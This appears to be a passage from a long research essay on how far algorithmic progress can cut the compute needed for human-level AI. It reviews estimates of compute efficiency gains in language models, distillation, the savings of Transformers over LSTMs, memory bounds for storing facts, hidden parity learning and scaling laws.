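The smaller factors, such as 50 or 800, are the relevant ones for estimating how much compute could be saved on what today's best method already does. But the estimate for re-running evolution describes a crude search continued until it reaches human intelligence. If evolution was far past the point where extra compute helped it much, the right comparison is getting Rebel to play at Stockfish's level, and an enormous saving is more plausible. Nobody knows whether evolution was past that point.

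### First algorithms and mature ones

Sherry and Thompson compare the first algorithm for each problem with the last, so their figures mix savings over naive methods with savings over good ones. For example, on a list of a million numbers, Kadane's algorithm takes about 10^12 times fewer steps than Grenander's first one, but only about 20 times fewer than the n log n algorithm that came just before it. If Grenander had spent a little longer looking for a faster algorithm before publishing, Sherry and Thompson would have recorded a much smaller saving for the same final algorithm.

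Large speedups of mature methods are rarer, but they do occur. Mixed integer programming became tens of thousands of times faster after commercial programs for it already existed, and factoring became about nine orders of magnitude faster at common key sizes when the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve. Sorting algorithms that can only compare items have improved almost not at all since merge sort, and practical matrix multiplication has improved little since Strassen. A method's age is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to the minimum compute. The amount of work people have put into it is a better guide, though the recent drop in the matrix multiplication exponent shows that this can also mislead.

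The record also has biases that make large savings look more common than they are:

- Textbooks favour problems with interesting algorithms, and a clever improvement is one of the things that makes a problem interesting. Using books from every decade reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.
- People who write about progress tend to choose the fields with the most of it. Grace recommends relying more on competitions and on problems that someone picked before the results were known.
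- A better growth rate may help only at sizes nobody uses. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the actual steps for 65% of their problems and found that constant factors had not generally grown. But the remaining problems include matrix multiplication, and complicated algorithms are both harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

Other biases make the record understate how often cheaper algorithms exist. The record contains only algorithms that people found, and many problems received little attention. The survey also excludes approximate methods, which are the most relevant to AI. Researchers found better algorithms for 34% of the existing problems in the 1970s but for a smaller share in later decades, which could mean that algorithms were near the minimum possible compute or that the remaining improvements were harder to find.

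A forecaster could use this record by first judging how naive the known method is. If it is a first attempt that nobody has tried to improve, a 50% chance of saving half the available orders of magnitude seems about right, or too low if the method takes exponential time. If many people have worked on the method for decades, a thousandfold saving should get a much lower probability, perhaps 10% or 20%. Re-running evolution counts as a first attempt, but it might not work, whereas the first algorithms for textbook problems certainly do.

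## How much cheaper have AI capabilities become after they were first reached?

AI developers have repeatedly reached a capability using a lot of compute and then reached it again using far less. In each case, the first success showed that a certain amount of compute was enough, and later work showed how much of that amount developers could do without.

Researchers fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and compare the training compute of models that reached it at different dates. They call the decline in compute over time algorithmic progress. This excludes gains from faster chips, but it usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

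If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it has fallen by a factor of r^t, or t × log10(r) orders of magnitude. If r is 3, the requirement falls by 0.477 orders of magnitude a year and by 4.8 in a decade, which is a factor of 59,049. A capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^20 after a decade. At that rate, a ten-billion-fold reduction would take 21 years, if it were possible at all.

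### Early estimates

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a result depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. An old model can reach a low level with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. But it might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a high level, in which case nearly all the improvement seems to come from newer methods.

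The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and fitted those factors to the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Every 8.4 months, developers needed only half as much compute to match the same performance, so the requirement fell by a factor of roughly three each year. The 95% confidence interval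 for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Anson Ho, the lead author, has since described the weaknesses of this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimate relies on the clearly false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval around three times a year runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

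### Newer estimates

A single test rarely lasts long enough to measure a trend, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families that Meta had released, since the models in each family shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

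The central estimates for the three families were 4, 5 and 20 times a year, with a total range of 1 to 50. A low k makes extra compute look less useful, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Twelve models are a small sample for estimating a number that affects the results this much.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives a still higher estimate. It estimates catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability after some model first reaches it. This is easier to observe than progress at the frontier, which depends on what older methods would have achieved with more compute. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten tests, the paper takes the models that reached that score with less compute than any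 earlier model and fits a line through them. The median fall between 2023 and 2025 was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60.

One of the comparisons behind these figures is between two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out 7.5 months apart. The later model did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40 times a year. But it reasons at length before answering, and producing so much more text makes it more expensive to use, so part of the compute has moved from training the model to running it.

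In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. A commenter said that such a wide range showed the method to be unreliable. Developers also increasingly tune models to the tests, which exaggerates the trend. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and another model that had used unusually large amounts of compute lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, close to the author's estimate of 20-fold.

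Even if 60 times a year is right for these two years, that rate can't last. In a decade it would reduce a requirement of 10^25 FLOP to about 16 million operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a more controlled approach. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly documented recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of training text. They trained models from scratch on many combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each, and tested them on ten fairly easy tasks. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total.

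The table compares these estimates. Its last column assumes that each rate holds for ten years, which is doubtful for all of them and impossible for the highest.

| Source | What it compares | Fall per year | Range given | Orders of magnitude in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | none | 2.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64, with updated data | 4.8 |
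| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models on 38 tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 7.8 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | 12 to 18 |
| Patel and Han | Small models trained from scratch, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | 2.0 |

Ho's own guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. This includes the training that developers do after the main run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing research from 2024.

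Some of the agreement around three times a year is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another comes from the price of using models, not from the compute needed to train them. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more to train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that one or two orders of magnitude of extra training compute reduce the compute for each run by about one order of magnitude. A fall in one kind of compute may therefore hide a rise in the other.

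### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they start from different models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared by all developers from differences between developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of only 7.5 over the period the paper covers. But at any one time, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others, and the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

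Those figures are consistent if the first model to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary. Shared progress and the largest gap between developers multiply to about 460, and differences between individual models can account for the rest. An 8,000-fold fall in compute after a capability first appears therefore doesn't mean that everybody's methods became 8,000 times better. But the comparison with a wasteful first attempt is the relevant one when asking whether a method exists that needs less compute than re-running evolution.

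Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at the best models instead of the average or the first. They used earlier generations of models to estimate the highest scores developers could get from a given amount of compute in the main training run, then checked whether later models did better. The old limits still described later models well on four of six tests, but the limit kept rising in mathematical reasoning. So on some tasks the most efficient models may have improved much less than the trend among typical models implies.

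Ho finds a rate of 10 times a year hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. That rate would mean a million-fold saving in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models with many similarities in design. One explanation is that most of the saving came from data, which Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

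Patel and Han's experiment supports this. At 10^19 FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both together cut it by a factor of only about 15, less than the 44 you would get by multiplying the two factors. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a far larger sample of the web, which its creators filtered with a program trained to predict which pages help a model learn.

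Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less than small ones. Large models have room for almost any text, including poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity, and strict filtering leaves them with too few pages. Patel and Han also didn't test text that people or AI systems write for training, so their experiment can't show how much of the progress in commercial models comes from data.

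### Savings that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an estimate that amounts to a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind it. They focused mainly on the Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. Before that, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can look directly at every earlier piece.

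The first experiments replaced one component of a small modern Transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

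Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76:

- a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text
- a factor of 3 from better data
- a factor of 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into pieces.

This left a gap of about 290 between what they could explain and 22,000.

To find out whether the gap depended on scale, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with C FLOP:

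- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The exponents determine how quickly each design improves with more compute. For the two losses to stay equal, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each time the Transformer gets ten times more compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times more to match it, so the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute grows by a factor of 2.4.

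According to these curves, an LSTM needs roughly 15 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, about 90 times as much for one trained with 10^18, and about 3,000 times as much for one trained with 10^22. The Transformer therefore saved much less compute on small, inexpensive experiments than on the largest training runs.

A change in how developers divided their compute had a similar effect. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that the two should grow at the same rate. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 46 at 10^25. The saving grows because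 the older advice gives larger models far too little training text.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. The total saving relative to an LSTM comes to about 3,360 times:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed Kaplan's advice
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6 times from everything else they included.

Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two account for 88% of the saving. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap could come from better data, smaller improvements that the total leaves out, or errors in either estimate.

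The 3,360 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which used roughly 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and much less time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The exact multipliers are therefore very uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that savings can grow with scale, because the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

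A yearly rate of progress is therefore hard to interpret, because it can reflect growth in compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose nobody invents anything after the mixture-of-experts Transformer, but developers keep training it with more compute each year. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the models are getting larger, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress.

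*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute, so capabilities would eventually stop improving if developers stopped increasing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such effects as weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress. For example, the yearly savings from better algorithms might be smaller under a legal limit on compute than when compute was growing four- or fivefold each year.

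### Learning from an expensive model

A later model may need less compute because its developer can learn from an earlier one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

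Counting only the student's training, that is a 33-fold reduction in compute. But anyone who doesn't already have BERT must train it first, which brings the total to 103% of the original compute. If ten different students shared one teacher, each would take 13% on average, including its share of the teacher's training. Distillation is therefore very good for spreading a capability, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach that capability for the first time. Ho similarly argues that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less, but it doesn't show how to get greater abilities from the same 10^25 FLOP.

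The same problem arises when developers use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Most published figures cover only the small model's training run and omit the compute needed to produce the text.

A developer can also reuse another developer's methods. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and publishes everything it learned, and a second company uses the findings to train an equally capable model from scratch with 10^24 FLOP. The second company's method needs a tenth of the compute and doesn't use the first model. This is evidence that a more efficient method existed all along, although people may have needed the first run to find it.

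Whether an estimate should include distilled models therefore depends on its purpose. Ho and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know how capability depends on a model's own training run. MIRI's author included them because later developers will in practice have earlier models to learn from. Including them is right for predicting how soon a small company or a criminal group could copy an existing capability, but wrong for asking whether the first company could have reached it with less compute.

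Nobody knows how much of the measured progress comes from imitation, since developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs. Some evidence suggests that imitation isn't the main cause. Ho notes that studies which try to exclude distilled models and machine-written text still find very fast progress, and MIRI's author notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models. But if developers conceal distillation, excluding the known cases won't remove its effect.

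Training-speed contests avoid this difficulty. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, participants compete to train a small language model from scratch to a set loss in the least time, using a fixed collection of web text and eight chips of a specified type. Within about a year, they reduced the time from 45 minutes to under 3, without a teacher model or better data. Some of this fifteenfold speedup came from code that made better use of the chips, so the number of operations fell by a smaller factor. The model is also tiny by current standards. Still, the contest shows that a method many skilled people already used could be made much more efficient without imitating another model.

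The first developer of human-level AI will have no such system to copy, but it will have human writing, which came from brains that evolution took about a billion years to arrive at. A method that needs less compute may use that writing, since people already have it. But the rates in the table don't show how much compute the writing saves compared with re-running evolution, because nearly all the language models being compared learned from human writing.

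### Giving old methods more compute

Another way to test claims about algorithmic progress is to ask how much compute an old method would need to do what a new one does. Yudkowsky applied this test to Cotra's report, which assumed that the compute needed would halve about every two and a half years. That rule, if reliable, implies that methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2, which came out in 2019, with only about twice its compute, and that programs based on 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, both of which he doubted.

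The experiments with LSTMs support him on GPT-2. If the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted hold at larger sizes, an LSTM would need about 600 times as much compute to match an early-style Transformer trained with 10^21 FLOP, which is roughly GPT-2's scale. That estimate could be wrong by a large factor, but the true number is unlikely to be near two. A slow average rate of progress can be a poor guide to a short period that includes a major design change.

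In the comments on the dialogue, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether support vector machines could match the best image classifiers with any amount of compute, given the same training data. Support vector machines are a much older method, popular before neural networks took over, that sorts examples into categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Kosoy also asked whether chatbots in the style of Eliza could compete with GPT-3, however large people made them. Eliza, from the 1960s, used hand-written rules to turn a user's statements into questions, so a faster computer would only produce the same questions sooner.

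Mark Xu replied that each algorithm makes good use of extra compute only within a certain range, an idea that also explains the chess experiments. He guessed that within an old algorithm's range, a new one might reduce the compute needed by only about a factor of ten. Patel and Han think recent work on model design mattered mainly because it extended the range. It often let researchers train larger models without training breaking down, a benefit the factor of 3.7 doesn't capture.

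Xu also thought forecasters could handle this by measuring all compute in terms of one year's methods, such as those of 2020. A FLOP spent with 2030 methods would equal some number of 2020 FLOP, and that number might grow fairly smoothly over time. Kosoy objected that the conversion may not exist. If 2020 methods stop improving before they reach some capability, no realistic number of 2020 FLOP would match the compute a later method uses to reach it. She also saw no reason why a smooth relationship between compute and performance should continue across very different algorithms.

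Gundlach and colleagues' results fall between these positions. An LSTM can match a Transformer's performance with some multiple of its compute, but that multiple changes with the amount of compute. No amount of compute would let Eliza match GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition allows for such cases by leaving the compute saving undefined when one of the two methods never reaches the required performance.

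If a developer has already demonstrated a capability with a known amount of compute, past cases suggest that the compute needed will fall at least several-fold within a few years, and often by one or two orders of magnitude, with some of the reduction coming from imitation. If the figure is an extrapolation, such as the compute a current model would need to reach human level, it might be much too high because a better design might improve faster with scale, or far too low because the current design might stop improving before it reaches that level.

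The results also bear on the dispute over whether the size of evolution's compute requirement is evidence about other methods. Suppose, for illustration, that evolution scaled like an LSTM and a better search scaled like a Transformer. On the fitted curves, if evolution needed 10^43 operations, the better search would need about 10^34.6, which is 8.4 orders of magnitude fewer, because of a difference in exponents of 0.026. If evolution needed 10^60, the better search would need about 10^46.8. The better search's requirement would rise with evolution's, as the defender of the log-uniform rule expected.

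Those numbers aren't reliable forecasts, because they extrapolate curves fitted at around 10^17 FLOP across at least 26 orders of magnitude, and because evolution didn't train a language model. If evolution differs from a better search as much as Eliza differs from GPT-3, the critic is right that the compute one needs is unrelated to the compute the other needs. Related neural network designs fit the defender's view better. The more two methods differ, the less reason there is to expect their compute requirements to be related, and evolution differs greatly from anything developers do.

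## Does learning from data set a minimum on compute?

An intelligent system knows some facts that can't be deduced from a pattern, such as that Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014. The system must have read this somewhere and stored it, just as adding up a million arbitrary numbers requires looking at every one. Human-level AI would presumably need a great many facts like this, so any algorithm for it would need some minimum amount of compute.

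The memory needed for unrelated facts has a proven minimum. Suppose a system must be able to learn the answers to any F unrelated questions, each with V possible answers. There are V^F possible sets of answers. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and it needs a different one for every set of answers, so

b × W ≥ F × log2(V).

Storing a million facts with 1,024 possible answers each takes 10 million bits, or at least 1.25 million 8-bit parameters. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *MLPs are Hebbians* that this bound applies to every possible model design. The proof counts possibilities, as the proof for sorting does. It assumes that the facts are unrelated. A system that can work out some of the facts from others needs less memory.

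### From facts to operations

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts language models can hold. They trained models on invented biographies with random details, such as birthdays and employers. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits. They estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together contain about 20.5 billion words.

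So a system that needs 14 billion bits of facts needs about 7 billion parameters. To learn the facts from those books and articles, it has to read roughly 20.5 billion words and set each parameter at least once. Counting each word read and each parameter set as one operation gives a minimum of about 3 × 10^10 operations.

Actual training runs use far more compute than this minimum. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) reports training models with 9.9 billion parameters using 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 20 billion times the minimum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 24 trillion times the minimum.

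Most of the gap comes from the way these models learn. An ordinary Transformer uses every parameter for every token, so one with 7 billion parameters performs 42 billion operations for each training token. It also has to be trained on each fact many times. The counting argument doesn't require either of these.

Cutting the repetition already saves compute. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model twice as large could therefore hold the same facts after a tenth of the repetitions, with a fifth of the compute. Garcia and colleagues avoid repetition altogether for one component of a language model by calculating its parameters from a formula, in a single pass through the facts. The number of parameters needed grows with the number of facts at the lowest possible rate. But trained components still seem to hold more facts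 per parameter, and the formula needs a clean list of questions and answers, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

A model can also look things up instead of using all its parameters. Cheng and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, added a large lookup table to a mixture-of-experts model. The model uses the last few tokens to find the right entries, so the table can grow without adding operations per token. Predictions kept improving as they enlarged the table to about 13 billion parameters. But when they held the total number of parameters fixed and gave too many to the table, predictions got worse. A table can supply names and stock phrases, but it can't replace the computation a model needs for reasoning.

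### How close storage is to its minimum

Memory can be reduced much less than compute can. An 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models still stored 2 bits per parameter after their parameters were rounded to 8 bits. Memory could therefore shrink by at most another factor of four, unless the facts turn out to be related.

The measured memory capacity depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 with random labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text took up about 7 terabytes, so it can have memorised only a small part of it. Morris and colleagues found that models start to learn general patterns once their memory is full.

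The counting bound holds even for results that seem to beat it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that the width of the smallest model able to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their models also had a table with one row for each person or thing, and for the largest set this table contained 99% of the parameters. Across all parameters, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) describes designs in which the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of facts. By the counting argument, each parameter in these designs must hold more bits as the number of facts grows.

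Evidence also suggests that years of progress haven't reduced the memory needed to store facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure. Among 100 models that anyone can download, newer ones knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge depended more on total parameters than on the parameters used for each token. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which may exaggerate the link between knowledge and size.

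To recognise a cat, a system has to store a lot of knowledge about whiskers, ears and fur. But a simple learning algorithm can learn complicated knowledge, perhaps with very little compute, so the need for this knowledge doesn't rule out a single insight that makes image recognition much more efficient, as some people have argued it does. Facts therefore set a firm minimum on memory but a very low one on compute. If the log-uniform rule starts from 3 × 10^10 operations instead of 10^23, the chance that 10^33 is enough for human-level AI rises from 50% to 69%.

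### A hidden parity

Working out what a small dataset implies can take an enormous amount of compute. The standard example is learning a hidden parity. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a 1,000-bit string. You see random strings, each labeled according to whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and you have to find the positions.

There are 2^1000 possible sets of positions, or about 10^301. Any wrong set predicts the right label for exactly half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 1,010 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is below one in a thousand, but checking every set would be infeasible.

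Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer in about 1,000³, or a billion, operations. Each example is an equation with 1,000 unknowns, one per position, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. An unknown is 1 if its position is among the chosen ones and 0 if it isn't. The method adds one equation to another to remove the unknowns one at a time.

If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, about 2,500 examples still determine the answer, but elimination fails because adding equations also combines their errors. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 50 is wrong 49.999% of the time, which makes it almost useless. You could keep drawing sets of 1,000 fresh examples until one had no errors, but each set has only a 0.9^1000 chance of that, so you would need about 10^55 operations. In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman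 published a faster method, whose running time is exponential in n/log n for strings of n bits, but it is still far slower than elimination. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, though some encryption schemes depend on none existing.

Methods that use only averages perform poorly even when every label is right. In 1993 Michael Kearns defined a class of learning methods that use statistical queries instead of individual examples. A query might be how often the label is "odd" when the third bit is 1, and the answer is accurate to within, say, 1%. The labels from any two different sets of positions agree on exactly half of all strings, so almost any average is nearly the same whichever set is correct. At 1% accuracy, an answer may rule out no more than about 10,000 sets, so working through all 2^1000 would take about 10^297 queries.

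This is relevant to AI because neural networks learn in a similar way. In gradient descent, the usual training method, each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error over a batch of examples. Ordinary networks fail to learn long hidden parities. But in 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that a specially constructed network, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, though developers don't build such networks.

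Different data can make the problem easy. Suppose each example also shows a running total that records, after every bit, whether the chosen positions so far contain an odd number of 1s. The total changes exactly when a 1 appears in a chosen position. One average per position is then enough to tell whether that position is chosen, so the same class of methods needs 1,000 queries instead of 10^297. Text in which people show their working may help language models in much the same way.

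The example supports the critic in the 2021 debate, who doubted that the compute one algorithm needs is evidence of how much a very different one needs. Wrong labels make little difference to averaging methods, but they turn elimination from one of the best methods into one of the worst. Someone who knew only that an averaging method needed 10^297 queries couldn't tell whether another method would need 10^9 operations or 10^55.

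Evolution is probably an averaging method too, since natural selection favours traits that work well on average over many lives. Leslie Valiant built a mathematical model of evolution on this idea, and in 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the model can learn exactly what a restricted form of Kearns's queries can. If the model is a fair description of real evolution, then whatever evolution found can't have been as hard for an averaging method to find as a long parity. A method that learns from individual examples might still find the same thing with far less compute, but Feldman's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a method exists.

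### What scaling laws limit

Neural scaling laws, such as the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and Transformers, can look like minimums. They relate a model's loss L to its training compute C by

L = E + K × C^(−γ),

where E is the loss that no model can get below. For the Transformer, γ is 0.093, so halving the part of the loss above E takes about 1,700 times more compute.

E sets a minimum on loss because it is a property of the data: even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. It doesn't set a minimum on compute. K and γ only describe how one family of models performed when trained in one way on one collection of text, and another method could have a smaller K or a larger γ.

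A smaller K reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every loss. Epoch AI depicts this kind of gain as a leftward shift of the whole curve of capability against compute. If γ is 0.093, cutting K by 10% reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.1. A larger γ gives a saving that grows with compute, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have given a saving of this kind.

Recent work is mixed on whether better designs or data change the exponent or only the constant. For unrelated facts, the counting bound rules out a better growth rate for memory, and models already seem to achieve the best one. Only the constant can improve, though by a lot when the original data is poor. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as many of those facts. Marking the useful passages with a special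 token reduced the shortfall to a factor of two.

Basareh and colleagues show that poor training can produce a poor exponent. When they tuned only two settings, as earlier studies had done, the number of parameters outside the table grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. When they tuned more settings, it grew only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. Fuller tuning also let models use patterns, such as relations that hold in both directions, to memorise related facts with fewer parameters. With the limited tuning, models had to be as large for related facts as for unrelated ones.

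The lookup table from Cheng and colleagues might have improved the constant, the exponent or both. At 6 × 10^20 FLOP, moving about a fifth of the parameters that are inactive for any given token into the table reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. The best share to move was about the same at 2 × 10^20 FLOP. But these amounts of compute differ by only a factor of three, which is too little to show whether the advantage grows with scale.

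### How much efficiency remains

Since theory gives no useful minimum for AI, some people estimate the remaining savings by comparing AI with the human brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, puts them at about 12 orders of magnitude. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
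2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10^29, if the increase from GPT-4 was as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each operation were equally useful in both, GPT-6 would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.
4. Learning could become another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than in people, who spend little of their lives on focused study. Better data would help, and so would better algorithms than the ones evolution found by blind search.
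5. That makes 9 to 15 orders of magnitude in total, with a midpoint of 12.

The total depends heavily on the starting point, which was a projection from March 2025. If the starting point is instead 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs that year, the same reasoning gives 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. With either starting point, the reasoning implies that between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP would be enough to learn what a person learns.

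At the midpoint of 10^17 FLOP, an ordinary Transformer with 7 billion parameters could train on only about 2.4 million tokens, the length of perhaps twenty books. A method that had to process all 20.5 billion words in Wikipedia and the textbooks with the same compute would have about 5 million operations per word, so it could use only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. The minimum compute for reading and storing facts doesn't rule out such a method, but today's training methods need far more compute.

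The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. They come largely from interviews in which people guessed how large various improvements might be. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the person who made the estimate accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the model's range, and thought that even one more week of research could substantially improve the estimate.

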